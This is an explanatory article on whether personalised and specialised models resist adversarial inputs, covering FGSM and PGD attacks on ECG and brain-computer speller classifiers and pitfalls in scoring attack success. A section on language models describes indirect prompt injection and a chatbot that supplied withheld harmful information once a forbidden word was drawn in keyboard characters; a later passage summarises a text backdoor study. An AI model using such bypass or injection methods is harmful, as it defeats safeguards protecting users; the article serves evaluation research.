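# Are Personalised and Specialised Models Harder to Fool with Adversarial Inputs?

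## General, personalised and specialised models under attack

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered or created to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. It can be a photograph with pixel changes too small to see, or a carefully worded request to a chatbot. Most research on such inputs concerns general models, which learn from the data of many people or fields. Many models in use are narrower. A personalised model learns from one individual's data, and a specialised model learns from the data of one group, field or task. Few studies have directly measured whether this narrowing makes a model easier or harder to fool.

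A heart monitor worn on the wrist can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat, and use a neural network to label each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or something else. Its maker might train a general model on recordings from thousands of people, then train a copy further on the wearer's own recordings. *Remembering Everything Makes You Vulnerable* (Chatterjee, Aryasomayajula et al., 2024) describes a similar way of personalising a network first trained on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 clinical ECGs. If an attacker altered one of the wearer's recordings too slightly for a cardiologist to notice, and both models received it, which would be more likely to report the wrong rhythm?

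The evidence is fairly clear that general models can be fooled. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, used smooth alterations to attack a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition in reading single-lead ECGs and that labelled 88% of unaltered test recordings correctly. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings the network had originally got right. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs still belonged to the same class. *CPR*, a December 2025 preprint by Jia and Liao, describes the same kind of attack on a standard network using PTB-XL. The network's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.796 to 0.532. Neither study trained a model for a single patient, so neither provides evidence about a model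 personalised to its wearer.

Device makers have practical reasons to want the missing half. Han and colleagues altered the atrial fibrillation recordings so that the network would classify them as normal, and missing this condition can raise a patient's risk of stroke. They also point to pacemakers and defibrillators that act on ECG readings, and to people who might alter recordings to influence a clinical trial or an insurance claim. According to the National Law Review, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), lists "model evasion", meaning crafted inputs that deceive a model, among the cyber threats to AI-enabled devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, has since noted a sharp rise in the agency's security questions about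 AI devices, though its examples are poisoned training data and access to personal data.

The FDA draft also recommends that makers validate a device on data that represent its intended patients. With a monitor that tunes itself to each wearer after sale, the model that the maker tested and the model on the wrist are different models. If tuning raises the vulnerability, a security test of the general model gives too rosy a picture. If tuning lowers it, the maker has a cheap extra protection. (A monitor that keeps adapting has other weak points too: the attack in *ConformalShift* (2026) suppresses its alarms by reordering earlier events and leaves the waveform untouched.)

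### Ways to narrow a model

The simplest way to personalise a model is to train it from scratch on only one person's data, but one person seldom supplies enough examples to train a good network.

Fine-tuning avoids that problem. The developer continues training a general model on a smaller dataset from one patient, hospital or profession, usually in smaller steps so that the new data do not wipe out what the model already learned. Often the developer freezes some layers and retrains only the rest. A fine-tuned model therefore keeps much of the general model, which matters a good deal once the attacker has a copy of the general model.

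A third approach combines shared and personal parts in one system. For instance, several people may train a shared set of components, while each person's device learns its own weights for combining them.

Developers also specialise models by field or task. A hospital may fine-tune a language model on medical text. A bank may restrict one to questions about accounts, either by training it further or by adding standing instructions and filters to a general model. Instructions and filters do not change the model's parameters, so "specialised" can describe anything from a thoroughly retrained network to a general one with these restrictions added.

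Much of the evidence on personalised models comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to the devices, called clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns the changed parameters, and the server combines the changes and sends out the result for another round. In the basic version, FedAvg, every client ends up with the same general model. Personalised versions such as FedEM, which uses shared components and personal weights, give each client its own model. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) compares FedAvg, FedEM and purely local training under attack.

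### How an attacker alters an input

An attacker who may change an input without limit can always succeed, for example by replacing a normal heartbeat with a recording of a diseased one. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The most common budget limits the change to any single value, such as one pixel or one moment of an ECG, to a small number $\epsilon$ (the max-norm, or $\ell_\infty$). Others limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs ($\ell_2$). Budget sizes are not comparable between the two measures, and sizes chosen for photographs do not carry over to heart signals.

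Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an input in a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how steeply the loss rises as each input value rises. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, and the attacker moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The result is the altered input $\tilde{x}$.

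Such small steps do damage because they add up. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the products. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A ten-second ECG sampled 500 times a second has 5,000 values per lead, so a change that is negligible at each moment can still change the sum substantially. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. Consistent with this, one network misclassified 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

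Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. At each step $t$ the attacker computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step has gone beyond it. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient each time, PGD can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM takes one straight jump.

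A model that withstands FGSM may still fall to PGD, so surviving FGSM is weaker evidence of robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. FGSM offers no comparable assurance. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that the field has a history of defences that looked sound under weak attacks and then failed under stronger ones.

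Attacks on heart signals need a further adjustment to look realistic. Han and colleagues found that ordinary PGD left square-edged steps in the trace that no heart would produce, and clinicians picked out the altered recording 95% of the time. The team then averaged the change over neighbouring moments and optimised the smoothed version. Clinicians picked out these altered recordings 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing between the two recordings in each pair.

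### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and the attacker needs the model's parameters $\theta$ to compute it exactly. Researchers therefore classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has something in between, such as the network's design without its parameters, or a related model.

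An attacker without access to the model's parameters can still use its answers to estimate how to alter an input. NIST reports that recent techniques often need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, building the altered input on a substitute model and then using it against the target. A substitute for a personalised or specialised model is often easy to obtain. It may be the public general model from which the target was built, or the attacker's own personalised copy of the same product.

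Kim and colleagues show that the training method determines how much a dishonest participant in federated learning knows about the victim's model. Under FedAvg, the participant and the victim have the same model, so the attack is white-box. Under FedEM, their models share components but otherwise differ, so the attack is grey-box. If every client trains alone, the participant's model is only a substitute for the victim's, and the attack is black-box. An outsider has black-box access in all three cases. Personalisation can therefore reduce an insider's knowledge without changing an outsider's, so any claim that it "improves security" has to specify the attacker.

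Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how robust models are. Real attackers often use cruder methods. NIST describes a case in which investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation.

### Attacks on language models

An attacker targeting a text model composes the adversarial input from words or other characters instead of shifting pixels by a small $\epsilon$. The attack succeeds if the model gives an answer its developer has forbidden or follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. NIST distinguishes direct prompting, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect prompt injection, where the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. In one of NIST's examples,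 a chatbot withheld harmful information when a forbidden word appeared in plain letters, but supplied it when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

The perturbation budget is less clearly defined for language models. A study may limit the length of the added text or the number of attempts, or require that the meaning stay the same, and someone has to judge whether the answer counts as harmful. This makes two success rates for language models harder to compare than two for ECG networks tested with the same $\epsilon$.

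### Transfer and sensitivity

A personalised monitor can be harder to fool in two senses. An attack built on another model, perhaps the general one, may fail to carry over to it. The personalised model may also be less sensitive, so that even an attack built on the model itself needs a larger change to the input to succeed. The distinction appears in ordinary networks without personalisation. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on small photographs to withstand attacks, and the same network kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against the weaker black-box and transfer attacks.

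A personalised model can resist transferred attacks better than a general model and still be more sensitive to attacks computed on it directly. In an invented but plausible example, two linear models each take 1,000 input values, and a recording sits 5 points from the decision boundary in both. Every weight in the general model has size 1. Every weight in the personalised model has size 2, and 450 of them have the opposite sign to the corresponding general weights. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, FGSM on the general model shifts its score by $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ points and causes an error. The same altered recording shifts the personalised score by only $0.01 \times 2 \times (550 - 450) = 2$ points, because most of the changes cancel, so the diagnosis doesn't change. But FGSM on the personalised model shifts its score by 20 points, so an attacker who has that model could succeed with half the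 $\epsilon$ that the general model requires.

The two properties are also related. Earlier work cited by NIST found that an attack's transfer depends mainly on how inherently vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute model is. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the models differ, that the target is robust, or both. To tell these apart, a study must also attack the narrowed model directly, preferably with PGD. A weak direct attack can still understate the danger. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error rate was 17.9% under direct FGSM but 19.6% on examples built on an older network.

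Three measures recur in all such comparisons:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that it still gets right after the attacker has altered them.
- Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed.

An attack success rate depends on which attempts a study counts. Han and colleagues' 74% is a conditional attack success rate because they counted only recordings that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. If they had counted every wrong label after the attack, the total would also have included the network's ordinary mistakes.

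## How lower clean accuracy can look like lower vulnerability

A model that makes many mistakes on clean inputs has fewer correct answers for an attacker to change. If a study measures vulnerability by the number of correct answers lost, a poor model can look more robust than a good one. This is especially likely for personalised models trained on only one person's data, as when a federated learning client trains alone.

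### Three ways to score the same attack

Let $A$ be a model's clean accuracy and $R$ its accuracy under attack, both measured on the same inputs. Researchers combine the two numbers in three ways:

- The drop, $A - R$, is the fall in accuracy that the attack causes, as a share of all inputs.
- The conditional attack success rate, $1 - R/A$, is the share of originally correct answers that the attack spoils.
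- The error under attack, $1 - R$, is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong once the attacker has acted, including those it would have got wrong anyway.

Suppose a general ECG model labels 900 of 1,000 recordings correctly before an attack and 450 after it. A personalised model labels 600 of the same recordings correctly before an attack with the same perturbation budget and 300 after it.

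| Measure | General model ($A = 0.90$, $R = 0.45$) | Personalised model ($A = 0.60$, $R = 0.30$) | Which looks less vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, $A - R$ | 45 points | 30 points | Personalised |
| Conditional attack success rate, $1 - R/A$ | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Error under attack, $1 - R$ | 55% | 70% | General |

The drop in accuracy under attack makes the personalised model look less vulnerable than it is, because the drop cannot exceed clean accuracy. A model that starts at 60% can lose at most 60 points, however fragile it is. Error under attack is also an imperfect measure, because it includes mistakes that the model makes with no attacker present. These account for 40 of the personalised model's 70 points of error.

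A wearer choosing between the two monitors would probably face attacks only occasionally. If an attacker alters a randomly chosen share $q$ of the recordings, the overall error rate is $(1 - A) + q(A - R)$. This is $0.10 + 0.45q$ for the general model and $0.40 + 0.30q$ for the personalised one. The general model makes fewer errors for every $q$ from 0 to 1, even though its accuracy falls more under attack.

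Published averages can mislead in the same way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The 98 models that sort small photographs into 10 categories averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under attack. With the same attack budget, the 38 models that sort them into 100 categories averaged 66.61% and 32.12%. The drops are almost identical, at 34.1 and 34.5 points. But the averages imply that the attacks caused errors on 39% of the images the 10-category models had classified correctly, compared with 52% for the 100-category models. The total error rates under attack were 47% and 68%.

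Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give the identity that connects the measures. They split the error under attack into the "natural error", which the model makes on unaltered inputs, and the "boundary error", which comes from correctly labelled inputs that lie within the attacker's reach of the decision boundary:

$$1 - R = (1 - A) + (A - R)$$

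They also construct an extreme case. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips at every step of length $\epsilon$, so an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can always move an input to one with the opposite label. A classifier that has learned the pattern perfectly makes no errors on unaltered inputs but fails on every input under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, but its boundary error is zero because no alteration changes its answer. Similarly, a heart monitor that always reported a normal rhythm would lose no accuracy under attack, and an attacker could change none of its correct answers. In the constructed case, even the error under attack is lower for the useless classifier (50% against 100%), so a reader always needs the clean accuracy as well.

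### When the conditional formula holds

The formula $1 - R/A$ gives the true conditional rate only if the model also correctly classified, before the attack, every input that it classifies correctly under attack. This holds for an untargeted attack, which aims for any wrong label, provided the attacker may leave an input unchanged, because the attacker can then submit a recording that the model already mislabels without altering it.

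An attack that alters every input can accidentally correct some of the model's mistakes. If that happened to 40 of the 400 recordings that the personalised model had got wrong, $R$ would be 0.34 instead of 0.30. The formula would then give 43%, although the attack had still spoiled half of the correct answers. Counting the spoiled answers directly avoids this problem.

For studies that run several attacks, *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) both recommend taking the worst outcome for each input before averaging. If 100 attacks each fooled a different 1% of inputs, a study that reported only the best single attack would give an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who could choose among them would succeed on every input. Counting the unchanged input as one of the attacks also makes the conditional formula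 exact.

Carlini and colleagues also noted in 2019 that papers differed on whether an attack counts as a success only if the model first classified the input correctly. Papers still differ on this. *RDI* (2025) sets accuracy under attack equal to one minus the attack success rate. If both are measured over the whole test set, the personalised model above has an attack success rate of 70%. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that classify rows of a table and counts only the rows that the model classified correctly before the attack. That method would give a rate of 50%.

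*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions of a successful alteration: the model changes its prediction, gives a wrong label for the altered input, or gives a label that was wrong for the original input. According to the paper, these definitions nearly coincide when the model is highly accurate and the alteration is small. They can differ for a model with 60% clean accuracy, because the first definition would count an attack as a success even if it accidentally corrected one of the model's mistakes.

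### When personalisation raises clean accuracy

Fine-tuning on a wearer's own recordings may well make the model more accurate for that wearer, and the measures are then misleading in the other direction. Suppose that on one person's recordings the general model has $A = 0.80$ and $R = 0.40$, and the personalised model has $A = 0.95$ and $R = 0.475$. Accuracy under attack is 7.5 points higher for the personalised model, but the attacker still turns half of each model's correct answers into wrong ones.

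The wearer is better off, since the new monitor makes fewer mistakes with or without an attack. But the whole gain comes from better ordinary accuracy, so a maker who advertised it as protection against attackers would have the cause wrong. Reporting only the drop in accuracy, which grows from 40 to 47.5 points, would instead make the new monitor look more vulnerable.

### Easy inputs and hard inputs

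The conditional rate can compare models unfairly because it excludes the inputs each model already misclassifies, and these differ between models. The less accurate model may be tested only on easy inputs, which lie far from its decision boundary and are hard to attack, while the more accurate model is also tested on difficult ones.

In the first example, the equal conditional rates can hide a difference in vulnerability. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 recordings are clear and 400 are noisy. The personalised model gets all the clear recordings right and none of the noisy ones, while the general model gets all the clear ones and 300 of the noisy ones right. The attack then causes errors on 200 clear and 250 noisy recordings for the general model, and on 300 clear recordings for the personalised model. Both conditional rates are still 50%, but on the 600 recordings that both models originally got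 right, the attack succeeds 33% of the time against the general model and 50% against the personalised one.

The totals alone are not enough to determine this. With each model's $A$ and $R$ and the 600 shared recordings unchanged, the success rate against the general model on those recordings could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The lower half of that range is more plausible if noisy recordings are easier to attack, but confirming this requires the results for individual recordings.

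*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes a more elaborate measure that tracks accuracy over a range of attack budgets, relative to each model's clean accuracy. This shows how quickly a model degrades, but it does not solve the problem either, because each model still starts from its own set of correct answers.

The remedy is to attack both models on the inputs that both get right, but this shrinks the sample. Models with clean accuracies of 90% and 60% are both right on 50% to 60% of the test set, so a patient with 100 test recordings would leave 50 to 60 for the comparison. An attack success rate of 50% would then have a 95% margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points either way. The shared inputs are also mostly the easy ones. The comparison leaves out recordings that only the personalised model gets right, such as the wearer's own unusual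 heartbeats, and handling these may be the reason for personalising the model. A study can reduce these problems by also reporting accuracy under attack on the full test set and separate results for the inputs that only one model gets right.

Testing each model only on inputs it classifies correctly leaves less room for bias when the models are similarly accurate. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) examines how PGD moves through the inputs of several retrained models, and uses 3,000 correctly classified test inputs per model so that existing mistakes do not distort the statistics. The models' clean accuracies range from 84% to 92%, so any two models are both right on at least 68% of the full test set.

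Attacks on shared inputs are useful because a less accurate model can also be genuinely more resistant. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a theoretical task in which one feature gives 95% accuracy and cannot be usefully altered by an attacker, while many weak features can be manipulated. A classifier must rely on the weak features to exceed 95%, and one with 99% clean accuracy can keep at most 19% accuracy under attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that higher clean accuracy generally went with lower robustness among 18 image classifiers. A personalised model's smaller drop might therefore reflect real resistance, its ordinary mistakes, or both.

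### Targeted attacks and base rates

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong label, such as "normal" for a recording of atrial fibrillation. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a dataset for testing classifiers on photographs with digitally added patches, measures success by how often the target label appears after the attack. That count can include inputs to which the model would have given the target label without any attack, and these shouldn't count as successes. Such errors are rare when the target is a randomly chosen wrong label from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but much more common for a heart monitor with three or four possible labels.

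*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how large this base rate can be. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that a trigger later produces the target label. The triggers in this study were whole writing styles, such as biblical prose or poetry. On a film-review task, a poisoned language model gave the target label to 94.70% of the reviews rewritten in biblical style, and a model trained on clean data gave it to 79.98%. On a hate-speech task with poetry as the trigger, the figures were 90.04% and 88.55%, so the backdoor added only 1.5 points. Rewriting had made some texts unlike anything in the training data and had changed the meaning of others. Shen and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's.

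Studies differ in what they remove:

- *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) counts only inputs whose true label is not the target. This excludes correct answers, but still credits the attacker with the model's ordinary mistakes if they happen to land on the target.
- *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, which measures untargeted attacks, subtracts the success rate of random noise with the same budget. The remainder is what the attacker gained by choosing the direction of the change.

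A comparison of general and personalised models needs at least the rate at which each gives the label in question on unaltered inputs, because narrowing a model can change how often it gives each label. Suppose the general monitor labels 5% of atrial fibrillation recordings "normal" before an attack and 45% afterwards, while the personalised monitor goes from 25% to 55%. The general monitor has the lower rate after the attack, but the personalised one has the smaller increase, at 30 points compared with 40. The increase has the same limit as the drop, however, because the attack could change only 75% of recordings to "normal" on the personalised monitor, compared with 95% on the general one. If the attack never undoes an existing "normal", it converted nearly equal shares of those recordings, 42% on the general monitor and 40% on the personalised one.

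### Guidance on comparing attack success rates

The 2019 guidance from Carlini and colleagues concerns defences, but most of it also applies to narrowed models. They ask researchers to report clean accuracy, since a defence that reduces it may not be worthwhile where attacks are rare and do little harm. They also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, up to a budget at which the attack always succeeds. The curve starts at $A$ and shows $R$ at each budget, so a reader can see whether one model resists larger changes or merely starts with lower accuracy.

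Carlini and colleagues' other checks test the attack itself. A larger budget should never reduce the success rate, many small steps should beat one large step, and white-box attacks should beat random noise. These checks can expose an attack that fails only because the model's gradients have vanished. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that targeted FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time and that a larger $\epsilon$ made it succeed less often, which is a warning sign. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

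Researchers have adopted only part of this. Bunzel found in 2026 that papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but seldom give that of a comparable ordinary model. Across the four benchmarks he studied, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or similar design. He reports this gap alongside accuracy under attack, without combining the two into one score. For a personalised or specialised model, the equivalent baseline is the general model's clean accuracy on inputs from the same person or field.

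Language models need further checks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement. They show how easily the first condition fails with a study that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival on the same model. The study's method drew 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival had a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 50 responses to each plain request, with no attack, from a model that an earlier study had rated among the safest. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful.

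The counterpart of clean accuracy here is the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses without an attack. In one set of 160 requests, models complied with between 31% and 52% when simply asked. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using dating apps. Suppose an attack raised compliance to 80% for both the 31% model and the 52% model. The refusal rate would fall by 49 percentage points for the first and 28 for the second, so the second would appear more resistant because it refused fewer requests to begin with.

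Errors in judging the answers can also make equally vulnerable models appear to differ. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and the judge correctly flags a share $t$ of successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, the expected measured success rate is $t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each model. A specialised model may well write differently from a general one, and a judge may also mistake the specialised model's inability to answer for a refusal. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model, defining exactly what the study measures, and checking that complying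 with each request would really be harmful.

They add that later researchers often cannot fix a poor comparison unless the original team kept detailed records. The comparison on shared inputs also depends on such records, because it requires both models' answers to every input before and after the attack.

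## How a change in the test inputs can look like a change in vulnerability

Even with a sound measure, a comparison of two models can mislead if they receive different inputs. Researchers usually test a personalised model on its own user and a general model on everyone, so both the model and the query distribution (the population of inputs that the attacker alters) differ. Standard protocols in brain-signal research encourage this. *Deep learning approaches for EEG-based healthcare applications*, a review of networks that read the electroencephalogram (EEG, electrical activity recorded from the scalp), distinguishes evaluations that train and test a network on one person from those that test it on people absent from the training data. Reported accuracy is often higher in single-person evaluations.

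A personalised model can seem less vulnerable than a general one because it was tested on inputs that are harder to attack. Suppose an attack fools a general heart monitor on 60% of the population's recordings and a personalised monitor on 40% of one wearer's, counting only recordings that each model labelled correctly before the attack. If the same attack fools the general monitor on only 38% of that wearer's recordings, the one-third drop in success rate came from the change in recordings, and personalisation did not lower the rate.

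### The eight-cell design

To separate the two effects, a study can test both models on both the wearer's and the population's held-out recordings, with and without an attack. That gives eight accuracies. These would fit the example:

| Model | Wearer, unaltered | Wearer, attacked | Population, unaltered | Population, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 92% | 57% | 90% | 36% |
| Personalised | 95% | 57% | 60% | 18% |

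Let $S(m, d)$ be the conditional attack success rate against model $m$ on inputs $d$, with $G$ and $P$ for the general and personalised models, and $u$ and $p$ for the wearer's and the population's recordings. The misleading comparison splits into two parts:

$$S(P,u) - S(G,p) = \underbrace{S(P,u) - S(G,u)}_{\text{change of model}} + \underbrace{S(G,u) - S(G,p)}_{\text{change of inputs}}$$

In percentage points, this is $-20 = 2 + (-22)$. Only comparing the two models on the same recordings isolates the effect of the model. That effect can also depend on whose recordings are used. On the population's recordings, personalisation raises the success rate from 60% to 70%. For the wearer's safety, the 2-point difference on the wearer's recordings is what matters. It comes entirely from the personalised model's higher clean accuracy, since both models get 57% of those recordings right under attack.

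The perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge must be the same for both models. If the attacker has the general model's parameters but only a substitute for the personalised model, the comparison also measures the benefit of keeping the personalised model's parameters secret. Neither model should have trained on the test recordings. The wearer's test recordings should preferably come from a separate session from the training recordings, because neighbouring seconds of one recording can be very similar.

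Testing many users helps, provided the way the study selects them doesn't affect the measured error. If researchers personalise a model for every participant and weight everyone equally, the general model's average error across individuals equals its error on the equally weighted population. The problem returns if they personalise only for people with plenty of data or unusually clear signals.

In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) carried out the half of this design that involves no attack. They trained models to recognise eight activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, from accelerometers worn by 15 people. They tested centrally trained, purely local, federated and personalised models on each person's data and on everyone's. Each person's local model was more accurate on that person's data than the central model was. Repeating these tests with an attack would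 complete the design.

### Why some people's signals are easier to attack

The simplest reason is that some inputs lie closer to the decision threshold than others. Suppose, as in the earlier linear example, that FGSM can shift a model's score by 10 points. If one person's recordings all lie 5 points from the threshold and another's all lie 15 points away, FGSM would fool the same model on all of the first person's recordings and none of the second's.

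*Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses the term "robustness bias" for cases where one group's inputs lie significantly closer to or farther from a decision boundary than other people's. But the distance also depends on the model. According to *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), moving the boundary to even out error rates between groups can shorten the average distance to it. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) argues that distance alone is an inadequate measure, because a model's reliance on high-frequency features can also make an input vulnerable.

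Signal strength matters because a change of fixed size is larger relative to a weak signal. Noise can also matter if it pushes recordings towards the threshold or hides the features the model uses.

The mix of normal and abnormal recordings can change an attack's overall success rate even if its success rate on each type stays the same. Suppose an attack fools a monitor on 20% of normal recordings and 80% of recordings of atrial fibrillation. The overall success rate is 26% for a wearer with fibrillation in 10% of recordings and 50% for a wearer with fibrillation in half of them. Models that predict blood glucose are also easier to fool for some diabetic patients than for others.

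Recording conditions are another source of variation. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, studied systems that check a person's identity from EEG. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine users. It was 7% to 15% when people reacted to images or imagined moving their hands. At rest it was roughly 31% to 50%, and two other ways of summarising the signals did no better.

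### The brain–computer speller study

A brain–computer speller lets people choose characters through their brain activity, which can be the only way for someone with severe paralysis to communicate. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked two types of speller in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*.

In the first, 40 characters flicker on a screen at different rates, from 8 to 15.8 times a second. When the user looks at one, the EEG shows activity at that character's frequency and its multiples. The decoder compares 1.25 seconds of signal from nine electrodes with sine and cosine waves for each of the 40 frequencies, and outputs the character whose waves match best. It measures each match with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which weights the electrodes to make the correlation as high as possible.

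The attacker cannot wait for the whole signal before altering it, because by then the speller has received it. Zhang and colleagues therefore prepared perturbation templates, fixed waveforms that an attacker can add to the signal as it arrives. For each user they made 40 templates, one to force each character. They built the templates from one block of 40 recordings and tested them on the other five blocks (200 recordings). The optimisation increased the signal's match with the attacker's chosen frequency, and stopped when the template had about 1/300 of the signal's energy (a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 25 decibels).

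The dataset covered 35 people, and the team used the eight for whom the speller worked best. The table gives their results and those for a second decoder, filter bank CCA (FBCCA), which received the same templates.

| User | Correct before attack, CCA | Correct after attack, CCA | Attacker's character, CCA | Attacker's character, FBCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 44% | 58% | 92% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 95% | 100% |
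| 12 | 90% | 26% | 75% | 97% |
| 22 | 82% | 11% | 91% | 99% |
| 25 | 90% | 78% | 17% | 90% |
| 26 | 90% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | 87% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 34 | 80% | 3% | 100% | 98% |

With the CCA decoder, the attacker could force any chosen character 70% to 100% of the time for six of the eight users. The attack worked less often for users 3 and 25. These rates cover all test recordings, including the one in 40 where the user already wanted the attacker's character. Those recordings account for most of the 3% that still counted as correct for users 26, 32 and 34.

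The second type of speller flashes the rows and columns of a 36-character grid. It detects the P300, a rise in voltage that typically appears 250 to 500 milliseconds after the user's chosen row or column flashes. This decoder does learn from each user's recordings. In the main test, with two users and 15 flashes of each row and column, the attacker's character appeared 95% of the time for the first user and 91% for the second. The team used the same template-size setting for both, but relative to the signal's energy, the first user's template was nearly three times as large as the second's.

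Zhang and colleagues also tested P300 decoders trained individually for eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. The attack forced the decoder to output the attacker's character between 3% and 100% of the time, depending on the patient. Accuracy fell from 79% to 3% for patient 1, but only from 100% to 98% for patient 8. Each patient had only 14 test characters, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

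### Was the resistance in the signals or the decoder?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the resistance of users 3 and 25 to individual differences. The flicker speller uses the same reference waves for everyone and recalculates the electrode weights for each recording, so the resistance can't have come from a decoder fitted to those users in advance.

With FBCCA as the decoder, the same templates produced the attacker's chosen character 92% of the time for user 3 and 90% for user 25, so the signals alone do not explain the resistance either. It depended on the combination of those users' signals, their templates and the first decoder.

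Oddly, the templates worked better on a decoder they were not designed for. One possible reason is that the direct attack was weaker than it could have been. To simplify the calculation, the team maximised a lower bound on the match with the attacker's frequency instead of the match itself. User 25's template was also the weakest relative to signal energy, about a third below the level at which the optimisation was meant to stop. A better attack on the original decoder might have removed some or all of the apparent resistance.

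Patient 8 is a stronger candidate for resistance in the signals themselves, since the attack also failed against a second P300 decoder, with a success rate of 4%. But both decoders were trained on patient 8's recordings, and the templates came from the first decoder, where they had already failed. To test whether personal training helped, the researchers would have needed to attack a general P300 decoder on the same patient's signals.

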